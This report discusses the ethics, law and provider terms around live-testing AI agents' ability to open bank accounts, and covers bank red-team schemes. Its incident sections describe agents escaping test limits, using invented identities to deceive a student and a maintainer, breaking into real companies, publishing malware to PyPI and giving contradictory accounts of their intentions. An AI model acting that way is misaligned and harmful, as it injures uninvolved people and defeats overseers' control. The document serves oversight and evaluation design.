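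A legislature could deal with most of this problem by requiring evaluators to register each test with a regulator in advance, naming the bank, the identities and the dates. A fraudster could not invent such a registration after being arrested. Accreditation would also screen people, but it has greater drawbacks. Jen Ellis, a cyber policy consultant who advises the British government, argues that it would "criminalise the individual, not the act", and it could exclude competent university researchers.

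Evaluators of AI agents also have a weaker case for testing without the company's consent than Wilson and Mislove had. Wilson and Mislove were investigating the hiring sites, and a site that discriminated had a strong reason to refuse. An evaluator mostly wants to learn about the agent, so if one bank refuses, another with similar checks may serve just as well. But banks with good checks are probably the most willing to take part, while a criminal would look for the bank with the worst. Tests at willing banks could therefore make agents seem less capable of opening accounts than they are. A legislature could fill this gap in the evidence by letting bank regulators order tests at the banks they supervise, without creating a defence that anyone else could use.

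## What harm can a live test do to people who never agreed to it?

A live test can take up outsiders' time, cost them money, and leave false information in their records, even if the agent fails. Several tests in 2026 caused such harm. None was designed to measure whether an agent could open a bank account, and in most, the evaluators did not intend the agent to reach a real service.

### The incidents of 2026

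The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its agents internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' filters against misuse. Between July 25 and 28, it ran a hacking exercise 122 times on imitation company networks, using seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 actions outside the limits of the test, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

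In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real project on GitHub, a website where programmers share their work. The project had nothing to do with the test. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), the agent had noticed that the developer's email address used a domain name that also appeared in the test environment. It used several invented identities to press the project's maintainer (the person who decides which changes to accept) to approve the code.

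Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, spotted the malicious code and posted a warning. Two of the agent's accounts replied that he was mistaken. Demir told Reuters, in an interview carried by NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student*, that their arguments made him wonder whether he was accusing someone wrongly. He checked again and stood by his warning, and the maintainer rejected the code. Demir learned he had been arguing with an AI agent only when AISI contacted him.

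AISI found no resulting real-world harm, which is fair if harm means damage to computers or data. But the agent took up Demir's time and publicly cast doubt on his judgement. The maintainer had to deal with an attack that a government body had unintentionally caused, and neither of them had agreed to take part.

The way AISI set up the test was part of the cause. Some agents received the wrong instructions, which made the task look impossible within its limits, but others went out of bounds with instructions that worked. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because earlier models had not seemed to need that instruction. A warning might not have been enough. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in later replays, Mythos 5 continued even when told that its target was a real person.

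AISI's general security monitoring eventually flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and staff stopped the runs within about an hour. AISI then told GitHub and the other affected people what had happened. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* reports that the Cabinet Office, which oversees AISI, did not immediately answer when asked whether anyone had contacted the police.

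After the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three break-ins, which it disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). A September assessment by Anthropic (2026) added a fourth incident, from January. In all four, the instructions told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration error in environments built by an outside partner had left the connection open.

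In one of these incidents, the fictional target had the same name as a real company. The model broke into the real company's systems, downloaded user data and deleted records. In another, a model scanned about 9,000 real targets and broke into one of them, then stopped once it identified the target as real. When Anthropic first reported the incidents, it had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

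In the incident closest to this subject, Mythos 5 tried to get money so that it could publish a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software. It needed an account, which required an email address, which in turn required a phone number. To pay for a number, the model tried to use credentials for online payment processors and to find cryptocurrency. It failed, but found another way to register. Fifteen real systems installed the package in the hour or so before PyPI removed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies checking new packages for malware. One system leaked its credentials, and the model used them to get into that company's database.

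This is weak evidence about whether an agent can obtain money, because the test was not designed to measure that and the model turned out not to need any. But it does show that an agent with no financial task may turn to payment services when a sign-up page asks for something it lacks. Anthropic later paused the run at an early point and asked the model why it was going ahead. The model replied that it would stop if it met identity verification that looked genuine. Evaluators should not rely on that reply, because Anthropic found that the model's answers to such questions contradicted each other.

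Agents stuck on very hard hacking tasks attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they got onto the internet and looked for answers there. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before the company knew whose agents were responsible, describes the work this caused. Staff worked around the clock, rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials, brought in forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement. The company also advised its users to replace their access tokens. Its chief executive later praised OpenAI's help with the investigation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, but that does not mean the company had agreed to the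 attack.

### Deliberate and accidental access

In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, objects to treating these incidents as one problem. He points out that OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment, Anthropic connected its agents to the internet by accident, and AISI did so on purpose. Meta also reported an accidental connection, after which one of its models exploited a flaw at another company. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that one of its models had attacked a real website in an environment run by Irregular, the partner involved in Anthropic's incidents.

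If evaluators believe an environment is sealed, they have no reason to ask outsiders for consent, but they must check that it is. If they connect it to live services themselves, they can work out in advance whom the agent might affect, limit what it can reach and ask those people's permission.

AISI's test falls in between, because the institute chose to connect the agents but did not expect them to contact anyone. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety group Apollo Research, called the experiment "good science and reasonable practice", although he thought it should have had dedicated monitoring from the start. That is a fair defence of letting agents download tools. But AISI had accepted the risk for earlier models and, by its own account, did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. The same defence would be much weaker for a second test run the same way.

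A planned live test of a bank's sign-up goes further, because the evaluator deliberately sends the agent to an outside organisation and so cannot call the contact unexpected. But a planned test can also be far narrower than an open-ended hacking exercise. An agent that can reach only one bank's application page, with a person approving each submission, is unlikely to get into an argument with an unrelated person, such as a student in Texas.

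### Harms particular to finance and identity

False information given to a bank is harder to remove than bad code, which a maintainer can reject and delete. The bank may pass the information on to credit bureaus, fraud databases and the authorities.

The worst harm could fall on a stranger whose details the agent uses by accident. The US Social Security Administration has issued more than 450 million numbers out of about 890 million usable combinations, and it does not reuse them. An invented number that follows the rules therefore has roughly an even chance of belonging to someone, living or dead. If an evaluator invents ten, at least one almost certainly belongs to someone. If the agent then uses that number to apply for a loan or card, a credit bureau could link the application to that person's file, where the credit check would usually stay for two years.

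A fraud record is more serious. In the UK, many banks share fraud cases through a body called Cifas, which normally keeps records of suspected fraudsters for six years. Banks may refuse to open an account for someone with such a record, or close the one they have. This could also happen to an employee who lent their real name to a test, if the bank mistook the agent's behaviour for fraud. Even if the employee agreed to the test, they probably did not agree to risk six years of trouble getting a mortgage.

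Test applications take up human reviewers' time, which can delay honest applicants in the same queue. Suppose an evaluator submits 300 applications and the bank sends 40 of them to reviewers, who spend 15 minutes on each. A large bank can easily spare those ten hours, but some of the honest applicants need an account before an employer can pay them.

Merchants can lose money if the test includes a purchase. When a card payment is disputed, the shop often has to return the money and pay a fee, and it may already have sent the goods. Even if the evaluator asks the shop for a refund instead, the payment processor may keep its original fee. The amounts are small, and the evaluator can repay them if it records which shops the agent used.

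False alarms are harder to correct. A US bank generally has 30 days to report suspicious activity after detecting it, and federal law forbids it to tell the customer about the report. An evaluator who admits to the test a week later can ask the bank to correct its records, but cannot find out whether investigators have already received a report. One more report makes little difference to authorities who receive millions a year, but it could matter a great deal to a real person named in it.

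A test could also make the bank's fraud checks stricter for honest customers. Banks use past fraud to improve their detection software. If a bank labels the 300 test applications as fraud, its software may become more likely to flag applicants who share their features, such as a new phone number or a short credit history. Many recent immigrants and young adults have both. At a bank with a million honest applicants a year, raising the share it wrongly refuses from 1% to 1.1% would turn away another 1,000 people. A few hundred test applications would probably not have this effect at a large bank, which has plenty of real fraud in its data, but they might at a small one. A bank that knows about the test can leave the applications out of its data.

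Accounts left open after a test are another danger. AISI's agents left accounts and instructions on GitHub, and agents in later runs found and used them. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol also picked up a login token that another company's agent had left in public. A working bank account in an invented name would be much more useful to a criminal than a GitHub account, so an evaluator who forgets to close a bank account leaves behind something a criminal could use for fraud.

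### Consent, deception and debriefing

The *Menlo Report* (2012), written for the US Department of Homeland Security, adapted the ethical rules for research on people to studies of computers and networks. It has four principles. Respect for persons requires researchers to let people choose whether to take part, and to consider people who are not subjects of a study but are affected by it through a computer system. Beneficence requires researchers to weigh likely benefits against harms and to reduce the harms. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gains from it. Respect for law and public interest includes obeying the law and being open about methods and results.

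A live test on a bank that doesn't know about it does worst on respect for persons and justice. Neither the reviewer nor the stranger whose number the agent happened to use gets a choice. They bear the burdens, while the most direct benefit goes to an AI company deciding whether to release a product. The public also benefits if the test leads to a safer model or a better identity check, which requires the evaluator to share what it learned.

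Research ethics allows some deception. Under the US rules for federally funded research, an ethics board can waive consent if the risk to subjects is minimal, researchers could not practicably do the study without the waiver, and the waiver would not harm the subjects' rights or welfare. Where appropriate, researchers must debrief subjects by explaining the study to them afterwards.

A bank reviewer who spends 15 minutes of a paid working day on a fictitious application probably faces no more than minimal risk. That is much harder to say of a stranger whose credit file picks up a false entry. But most tests kept secret from the whole bank would fail the practicability requirement, because a control team (a few people inside the bank who know about the test and can stop it) could agree to the test without telling the reviewers. The reviewers would still behave normally. They would not have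 consented individually, but their employer would have, as when a company sends its own staff fake phishing emails.

Debriefing is worth doing even when a test has gone wrong. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left and to notify the users it had contacted. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler warns that other organisations may not have comparable processes. In finance, debriefing would also be incomplete, because an evaluator can tell the bank, and the bank its reviewers, but the evaluator may not know that a stranger's file was affected. It is better to design the test so that no false detail leaves the bank.

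Ethics boards may not catch these problems. They usually review research on human subjects, the people about whom researchers collect information, and an evaluator can truthfully say that it is collecting information about software. The federal rules on human-subjects research also generally do not bind a private company that pays for its own research.

### Three disputed experiments

Two well-known studies got past university ethics boards in this way. In 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested whether someone could slip security flaws into Linux, the open-source operating system that runs much of the internet. Using false names, they sent its maintainers "hypocrite commits", small changes that appeared to fix minor problems but would have introduced worse ones. Once a maintainer responded, the researchers planned to point out the flaw and supply a correct version,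 so that nothing harmful would reach users. The university's ethics board decided that this was not human research.

The maintainers were furious when the study became widely known in 2021. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior, wrote that the community did not appreciate being experimented on, and he stopped accepting contributions from the entire university. Developers then rechecked more than 400 of its earlier contributions and found most of them fine. The researchers apologised and withdrew their paper. They said they had not asked permission because the maintainers would then have been watching for bad code.

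This was a real difficulty, but not a good enough reason, because the researchers could have asked a senior figure in the project to approve a test at some point over the following year without telling the reviewers. Most of the harm came from the loss of trust rather than from the few bad changes. A bank that uncovers one secret test might likewise freeze every account it can connect to the evaluator, including those of staff who had nothing to do with the test.

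In 2021, researchers at Princeton and Radboud University studied how websites respond to people who ask for their personal data under European and Californian privacy laws. They emailed website operators under invented names and asked about their procedures. Some emails cited the legal deadline for a reply. People who ran small sites, including some the laws did not cover, took this as a threat of legal action, and some sought legal advice. Princeton's ethics board had decided the study did not involve human subjects. Jonathan Mayer, who led the study, apologised, stopped the emails, wrote to recipients to explain and promised to delete their replies.

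A large company could have answered one of these emails in a few minutes, but the researchers had not anticipated how it would look to someone running a blog alone. Evaluators could easily misjudge a live test in the same way, because an application that a big bank would process automatically might worry the only compliance officer at a small credit union for a week.

The third experiment used AI to deceive people directly. Over several months, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions, to measure how persuasive the comments were. In some, the AI posed as a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor. For some replies, another model guessed the recipient's age, gender and politics from their earlier posts so that the comment could appeal to them personally.

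The forum's moderators complained to the university in 2025 that the experiment broke their rule against undisclosed AI comments. Reddit's chief lawyer called it morally and legally wrong. The researchers replied that they had checked every comment before posting it, that asking for consent would have made the study unworkable, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. The university's ethics committee had advised them to inform participants as far as possible and to follow those rules, but its advice was not binding. The researchers eventually decided not to publish.

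The Zurich researchers had a better argument about consent than the Minnesota researchers, because a forum's users have no employer who can agree for them. But they could have recruited volunteers to debate both people and software without telling them which was which. The results might have been somewhat less natural, but anyone who confided in an invented rape survivor would have known that the survivor might not be real.

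Few of the people who objected to these studies had lost much money. Many were angry mainly because researchers had used them without asking. An evaluator does not answer that complaint by promising a bank's customers that a secret test will do no lasting damage.

### The case for testing anyway

Criminals will use agents against real banks whatever evaluators do, and this is the strongest argument for live tests. If agents can already open accounts in false names, banks and AI companies need to know before the losses appear. But evaluators do not have to get this information secretly, since banks have even more reason than evaluators to find out what criminals' agents can do.

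The argument also depends on mock services being misleading, and the incidents of 2026 are strong evidence that they are. AISI had never seen an agent target real people with deception in this way, and Anthropic admits that its pre-release tests had given it no warning of such serious misbehaviour. Testers might have made the same discovery with someone who had agreed in advance to play the maintainer, but probably nobody would have thought to include a maintainer in the test.

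A live connection does not guarantee that an agent will treat the situation as real. In 72% of its actions during the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 described what it found on the real internet as part of a simulation. It had been told that it had no internet access, so an agent with accurate instructions might behave differently. Even so, an evaluator could burden a real bank and still learn only what the agent does when it believes the bank is fake.

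Supporters can argue that small harms are acceptable if they prevent much larger ones. Suppose, using invented figures, that 50 secret applications cost outsiders $10,000 in staff time and that there is a one in 1,000 chance the results prevent $100 million of fraud. The expected benefit is $100,000, ten times the cost. This reasoning is sound within limits, and rejecting it completely would also mean rejecting much useful undercover testing.

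But the evaluator has to compare the secret test with the best alternative, which is often a test that the bank has approved. If the approved test is 90% as likely to prevent the fraud, its expected benefit is $90,000. The secret test adds only $10,000, which the cost to outsiders cancels out. This calculation leaves out any value in respecting people's choices. It also assumes that the evaluator will tell the bank what it found or that the AI company will change its plans because of the result, since otherwise the test prevents no fraud.

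Small harms also add up when many organisations reason the same way. If 20 evaluators each tested ten models a year and submitted 50 fictitious applications for each model, banks would receive 10,000 such applications a year, even though each evaluator could accurately describe its own share as trivial.

The case for secret testing therefore depends mostly on whether evaluators can get consent. An evaluator that has not asked any banks cannot claim that consent is unavailable. Banks may refuse, especially those with weak checks. Negotiations may also take longer than the few months between models, although an evaluator can agree on a general arrangement before it knows which model it will test. If the test includes a purchase, the evaluator can buy from a shop that has agreed to take part.

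If every suitable bank refused permission and the danger seemed urgent, a very limited test without it might be ethically defensible, whether or not it was legal. The test would use only a consenting person's true details, involve a handful of applications and no outside merchants, and go through independent ethics review first. The evaluator would set aside money for compensation and tell the bank afterwards. Such a test would burden the bank little more than a customer who opens an account and changes their mind. But it would not show whether an agent could pass the bank's checks with a false identity, which is usually what people who want secret tests most want to learn.

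## What do providers' terms and test modes allow?

Most payment, banking and identity services forbid false details in live sign-ups and direct testers to a test mode. Test modes are safe, but they omit the identity and fraud checks that would decide whether an agent could open an account. At least one company's terms might not allow an evaluator to use its test mode to study an AI agent.

### Stripe's two modes

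A business that takes payments through Stripe has live keys and test keys, which are codes its software sends with each request. When the software uses live keys, Stripe passes the payment to the card network and real money moves. Stripe only simulates payments made with test keys, without involving any bank or card network, according to Stripe's *Testing use cases*.

Stripe's *Testing* tells businesses not to test with real cards, because the company's services agreement "prohibits testing in live mode using real payment method details". The ban seems to come from broader clauses. Stripe's general terms require customers to use its services "in compliance with the Documentation", which includes *Testing* (Stripe, 2025), and its payment terms allow only "bona fide commercial transactions" (Stripe, 2026).

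These rules can exclude a test even if nobody lies or loses money. Suppose an evaluator opens a Stripe account for its own small online shop, then has an agent buy a $5 item there with the evaluator's own card. This would break the rules because the evaluator is using a real card to test a live system, and the sale is not genuine. If the agent instead bought the item from an independent shop that uses Stripe, the evaluator would be the shop's customer, not Stripe's, so the shop's and card issuer's terms would apply instead.

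Stripe has a good reason for the ban, since an evaluator's series of $1 charges could look like card testing, in which criminals make tiny purchases to find out which stolen cards still work. At the peak of a wave of these attacks in 2022, Stripe blocked more than 20 million attempts a day. Banks may also approve fewer of a business's later payments if many of its earlier ones fail.

### Preset outcomes

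In Stripe's test mode, the card number determines the result. The number 4242 4242 4242 4242 produces a successful payment with any future expiry date and any three-digit security code. Other numbers produce a decline, a dispute or a particular level of fraud risk. Stripe always blocks one of these numbers as fraud. It rates another "highest" risk but blocks it only if the business's rules require it.

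In Stripe's test mode, the card number determines the outcome regardless of how the payer behaves. Stripe blocks every payment made with the always-blocked number and lets every payment made with the 4242 number succeed, whether a careful shopper or a crude bot enters it. In live mode, Stripe's AI models estimate the risk of each payment. Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention* gives an example of a payment with a risk score of 92, which Stripe blocked before it reached the card network. Because the tester chooses the outcome in test mode, the test can show how an agent handles a fraud block but not whether the agent would trigger one.

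An agent's reaction to a refusal is still worth measuring. The agent might report the failure, try another card or look for money elsewhere, as Mythos 5 did when it needed a phone number. An evaluator can return the same refusal in 100 runs and count how often each reaction occurs. According to Stripe, a fraud block produces the same response as any other failed charge, so the agent must decide what to do without knowing why the payment failed.

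One weakness of test modes is that the agent may recognise the test. Stripe publishes its 4242 test card number, and a model could easily have seen it in training. An agent that knows the card is fake may be more willing to keep trying, or may not bother to hide what it is doing.

### What the test modes leave out

Plaid connects apps to their users' bank accounts and also sells identity checks. Its *Sandbox overview* lists many differences between Plaid's test mode and its live service. The table compares Plaid's test mode with Stripe's, including the bank-linking feature covered in Stripe's *Test Financial Connections*.

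| Step | Stripe's test mode | Plaid's test mode |
|---|---|---|
| Document and selfie | No verification | No image processing |
| Comparison with outside records | No verification | No real identity databases, but real watchlists |
| Fraud or risk score | Set by the card number | Random for some products |
| Login at the customer's bank | Test banks that need no login details | Test banks with a standard username and password |
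| Payment or transfer | Simulated | Simulated, and may not change the balance |

Neither company's test mode can show whether an agent would pass an identity check. Both can show whether it finds the upload button and sends a file of the right type, but any image of that type would work as well as a passport. Plaid's test mode also sends no emails or text messages, so it can't reproduce even the easy step of returning a code.

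Signal, Plaid's product for assessing the risk of a bank transfer, returns random scores in test mode. These can mislead an evaluator more than Stripe's preset scores, because an evaluator who hasn't read the documentation might treat a random difference between two agents' scores as a finding.

The simulated transfers can also lead evaluators to misjudge an agent. An agent that sends $50 and then checks the account may find the balance unchanged and no record of the transfer. If it sends the money again, an evaluator might mark this as a serious mistake, even though the agent had good evidence that the first transfer had failed.

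Plaid recommends running a trial with live data after using its test mode, because real banks have quirks that the test banks lack. Since April 2026, it has offered new customers in the United States and Canada a free trial of this kind. A consenting employee could link their own bank account in the trial, but this would not test account opening, because the employee already has an account.

### Signing up

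Stripe requires businesses to give "complete and accurate" information about themselves when they sign up, and Plaid's *Developer Policy* (2026) forbids applicants to misrepresent their identity. An evaluator can invent any number of customers inside either test mode, but it must register its own account under its real name.

Plaid also forbids opening accounts by any route other than its public sign-up pages, and gives "creating developer accounts in an automated fashion or otherwise in bulk" as an example. An evaluator would have only a weak argument that an agent typing into the ordinary page is using the permitted route, because the example specifically mentions automation. Plaid records mouse movements and clicks in its customer dashboard, partly to detect abuse, so it might well notice an agent using the dashboard.

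Stripe's 2025 general terms allow only "people 13 years of age or older" to open an account. Stripe presumably meant to exclude younger children, but a literal reading also excludes software. The evaluator could reply that a person opened the account and used the agent as a tool, which is similar to how the Ninth Circuit described Perplexity's Assistant.

Both companies accept agents to some extent once an account exists. Plaid supplies a connector that lets an AI agent operate its test mode directly. Anyone who authorises an agent to use Stripe Projects, one of Stripe's developer tools, must agree to terms from March 2026 (Stripe, 2026). According to ConductAtlas' *stripe terms of service*, an automated summary of changes to Stripe's general terms, an agent's actions have been legally binding on the user since September 28, 2026. An evaluator whose agent accepts a paid plan during a test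 should therefore expect to pay for it.

The rules on security testing are stricter. Plaid requires "express prior written permission" before anyone tests its systems for weaknesses, by hand or automatically. Stripe forbids customers from bypassing technical limits or trying to access its non-public systems. Neither rule clearly covers an agent that only fills in a form, but both are more likely to apply if the evaluator describes the study as a test of the identity check's defences. In the United States, however, the same description could help the evaluator under the Justice Department's policy on security research.

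### Limits on using a test mode

A provider's terms can restrict what evaluators do even in a test mode. Plaid's *Developer Terms of Use* (2024), which govern its test mode, allow use "solely for internal evaluation of the Services". For free test accounts, the purpose must be to decide whether to become a paying customer. An evaluator who wants to study an AI model and has no interest in buying Plaid's services does not have that purpose.

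Publishing the results may be another breach. Without written agreement, Plaid's users may not "publicly disseminate information from any source regarding the performance of the Services". A report on how often an agent completed a sign-up is mainly about the agent, but it would also describe how Plaid's service performed if it added that Plaid's test bank showed the wrong balance and confused the agent.

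These terms probably exist to stop competitors from publishing unflattering comparisons, and Plaid may have no objection to a safety study. Asking is still sensible, because Plaid can end access for any reason with written notice. Plaid may also send customers compliance questions, which they must answer accurately within three business days. A person should answer these, because an agent could invent a business purpose and put the evaluator in breach.

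### Phone and cloud companies

Twilio, the phone company whose service METR used in 2023, has a test mode much like Stripe's. Certain "magic" phone numbers always produce a particular result, such as a successful message or an error for an invalid number. Twilio sends nothing to a real phone in this mode, so an agent can demonstrate that it can request a text message but can't receive a sign-up code.

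Twilio sells tools for building AI phone agents, but its acceptable use policy forbids attempts to break its security and the use of false identities to mislead people about who is calling or texting. A live test in which an agent phones a bank and claims to be a human employee could therefore break the policy, even if the evaluator opened the Twilio account honestly.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Google Cloud don't offer a practice version of their sign-up. AWS requires a working email address and payment method. Google has asked for a payment card even for its free trial, saying this helps it check that the applicant is not a robot. A test using an invented customer would still need a real card.

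Both companies allow much more automation after sign-up, because customers normally manage rented servers with software. An AWS customer can even use software to create additional accounts that bill to the first. Both companies also let customers run many security tests on their rented systems without asking first. This permission does not cover the companies' own infrastructure, so an evaluator may let an agent attack its rented server but not the sign-up page.

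Cloud providers' practice tools are useful for technical tasks. AWS offers a "dry run" for many server commands, which checks whether a customer has permission to run a command without running it. Google provides emulators that imitate some of its databases and messaging services on the customer's own machine. These tools could help test whether an agent can set up a copy of itself, but the test would start with the agent already having an account.

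### Details that belong to nobody

Test card numbers are one of several kinds of identifier reserved for testing or fiction. They look valid, but no real customer has them.

A card number has to pass an arithmetic check, the Luhn formula, which catches typing mistakes. Starting from the right, the computer doubles every second digit, subtracts nine from any result above nine, and adds everything up. The total must be a multiple of ten. In 4242 4242 4242 4242, the eight 2s add up to 16, and the eight 4s become 8s and add up to 64, for a total of 80. A payment form therefore accepts the number as well formed, but Stripe refuses it in live mode because it has reserved the number for tests and there is no customer account to charge.

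In the United States, the phone numbers 555-0100 to 555-0199 are set aside for fiction in every area code, so nobody can receive a text at one. The Social Security Administration never issues numbers that begin with 000 or 666. A mock bank that uses such numbers can't list a real person's number by accident, and a real bank's software can reject them immediately.

The UN's aviation agency, which sets the international standard for passports, uses an imaginary country called Utopia in its specimens. Modern passports contain a chip with a digital signature from the issuing country, which a border officer or identity vendor can check. Utopian passports fail this check because no government exists to sign them. Vendors also tend to reject specimens from real countries, which they can detect by looking for the word "specimen" or for document numbers that governments have published.

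Live services reject these details, so they are of little use for testing whether an agent could pass a real check, but they are very useful as a safety measure in a mock service. If an agent leaves the mock by mistake and submits its details to a real bank, the application fails without touching anyone's credit file. Similarly, a fictional company can be given a reserved web address, such as example.com or any address ending in ".test", which no real company can use. In Anthropic's tests, a model attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. A reserved address might have prevented the confusion.

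Test modes can contain real identifiers, however. Plaid's *Sandbox institutions* lists an invented bank called Houndstooth Bank with the routing number 021000021. A routing number identifies a US bank, and this one belongs to JPMorgan Chase. The number is harmless in Plaid's test mode, but an agent that reused it on a live payment form would be naming a real bank.

### What a breach can lead to

The most likely consequence is a closed account. Stripe can suspend a customer immediately if it reasonably believes that the customer's activity may increase the rate of fraud it observes. It can also delay payouts, hold money in reserve, or close an account without any breach. Its terms forbid anyone, including a colleague, to open a new account for the benefit of a customer it has removed. An AI company that collects its subscription fees through Stripe would therefore risk losing the ability to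 collect them that way.

Stripe is less likely to claim money after a small, honest test, because contract law usually compensates the other side for what it lost, and a few $5 payments cost Stripe very little. The 2025 general terms also limit each side's liability, with exceptions, to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. But that limit does not apply to losses from fraudulent transactions, and the customer normally has to reimburse Stripe for fines the customer caused. Most disputes go to a private arbitrator, who orders the losing side to pay the winner's reasonable legal fees.

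Being listed on MATCH, a Mastercard database that card processors check before they accept a new business, could do more lasting damage. When a processor drops a business for reasons such as fraud or breaking card network rules, it adds the business and its main owners to the list, normally for five years. A director listed after a careless test might therefore struggle to set up card payments for an unrelated company. Stripe's customers give up the right to make a claim against Stripe if the information it shares with card companies puts them on such a list.

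Individuals can end up in similar databases. In the United States, many banks consult ChexSystems, which lists accounts that banks closed because of suspected fraud or unpaid debts and usually keeps each record for five years. People have a legal right to see their file and dispute mistakes. An employee who lent their real details to a test could be listed in ChexSystems, as they could in Cifas in the UK.

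Plaid also reserves the right to report suspected crimes to the police or regulators, but breaking its terms is not in itself a crime. The usual remedy for breaking a contract is compensation. Legislatures decide what is criminal, and in the case about fake job profiles, Judge Bates refused to let websites' terms do so. A breach may still be a crime, for example if the agent gives a bank an invented name or returns after a company has refused access.

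## What would a partnership with a bank or identity provider allow?

A bank can agree to a test that its standard terms forbid. With the bank's permission, an evaluator could send an agent's applications through its real fraud checks and learn from the bank's logs why each one failed. Banks already accept much riskier tests, in which hired experts attack their live systems under a regulator's supervision. Nobody appears to have published a test like this where an AI agent tried to open accounts, but most of the necessary procedures already exist.

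### Authorised attacks on live banks

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which took effect in January 2025, requires important financial companies to undergo threat-led penetration testing. Testers work out who is likely to attack a particular bank and how, then imitate those attackers against the bank's live systems. Companies must do this at least every three years, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Cybersecurity ECB issues TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide*, and the European Central Bank (ECB) is responsible for the tests at the most significant banks.

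The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets the detailed rules. They cover systemically important banks, as well as payment companies that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years, unless the authority decides that a company's risks don't justify a test. The rules follow an older scheme called TIBER-EU, which companies can also join voluntarily, and the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) is a handbook for both. The UK has had its own scheme, CBEST, since 2014. According to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, regulators usually choose which companies to test, but a company can also ask to be tested.

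An EU test starts when the authority notifies the bank, which then has six months to write a scope document. The document lists the bank's most important functions, the systems behind them, and a "flag" for each system, which is a goal the testers try to reach, such as getting at confidential data. The bank's board and the authority must both approve it.

Inside the bank, only the control team and top management know about the test. The staff who defend the bank's systems are not told, because knowing would make them more alert than usual. The control team hires the testers, assesses the risks and is informed when a colleague notices something odd. Under the ECB's framework, the team should also plan how to prevent steps that would be mandatory in a real attack, such as contacting the police. The control team could therefore explain a suspicious test application before the bank reported it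 to the authorities, a safeguard missing from a live test run without the bank's knowledge.

The authority assigns a test manager, who checks the main documents, receives weekly updates and can refuse to certify the test if anyone cheats. CBEST is stricter, because the Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* requires testers to tell the regulator if they suspect that the bank has warned its security staff or left weak systems out of the scope. A test of an AI agent would need outside supervision even more, because both the AI company and the bank have a reason to prefer an easy test. If the agent fails to open an account, the company can say its model is safe and the bank can say its checks work.

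The control team can order a temporary or complete halt at any time if it fears damage. Testers must also have "kill switches" tied to the test's scope and end date. After at least 12 weeks of attacks, the testers have four weeks to write their report. Within ten weeks of the end of the attacks, they and the bank's defenders replay what happened. The bank must then produce a repair plan that gives the cause of each weakness, the proposed fix and who is responsible for it.

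These tests find weaknesses. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) summarises 13 assessments, in which testers used 469 tactics successfully. Some helpdesks did little or nothing to check who was contacting them. This is a kind of identity check failure, but it involved people trying to get into existing systems, not new customers.

These schemes concentrate on services whose failure could threaten a bank or the financial system, so account opening is not an obvious target, but it may still fit. An EU test includes at least three scenarios, one of which may involve a future or even fictional threat. A bank that counted account opening among its important functions could use that scenario to test what happens when an AI agent applies for accounts.

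Testers need permission even when a regulator is involved. According to the Bank of England's guide, testers must make sure they have permission for the systems in scope so that they do not break the Computer Misuse Act. That requirement applies even to tests the central bank requested, so an AI evaluator would need permission too.

### When the tester is an agent

Written permission, a control team and a joint replay would all work for an AI agent. Trust in the tester is the main part of the arrangement that does not apply to an AI agent.

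The EU rules rely heavily on who the testers are. An external team needs a manager with at least five years' experience, two more testers with at least two years each, five references from earlier work, and insurance that covers misconduct and negligence. CBEST testers must belong to a professional body with an enforceable code of conduct. A human tester who enters the wrong system can lose their accreditation and career.

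The threat of losing a career does not deter an agent, and after the incidents of 2026 a bank cannot rely on instructing it to stay in scope. The bank can vet the people who run the agent, but the limits on the agent itself have to be technical.

The stop procedure also relies on the tester working at human speed. In May 2026, the Bank of England, FCA and HM Treasury judged that the hacking abilities of current models already exceeded those of a skilled practitioner, at much higher speed and lower cost (*The Bank, FCA and HM Treasury joint statement on Frontier AI models*). Weekly updates are far too slow for such a tester. Even the hour or so that AISI needed to stop its agents would be too long, since an agent that submits an application every two minutes would send 30 in that time. Software that the agent can't change should limit it to the agreed web addresses and hold each application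 until a person approves it.

Banks have begun to consider such limits for their own use of AI. In September 2026 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reported on how firms use advanced models in cyber defence, and the Bank of England's *Frontier AI* discussed how to design a "harness", the tools and controls around a model. According to Mondaq's *Frontier AI And Cyber Resilience*, firms said the value they got from AI depended more on the harness than on the model. An agreement with a bank should therefore specify the harness as well as the model, because a change to either could alter the result and the risk.

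In the EU tests, the control team can give testers who get stuck a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, so that they can test the next defence. A bank could likewise let an agent past a selfie check it has failed, so that evaluators could see how it handles the next check.

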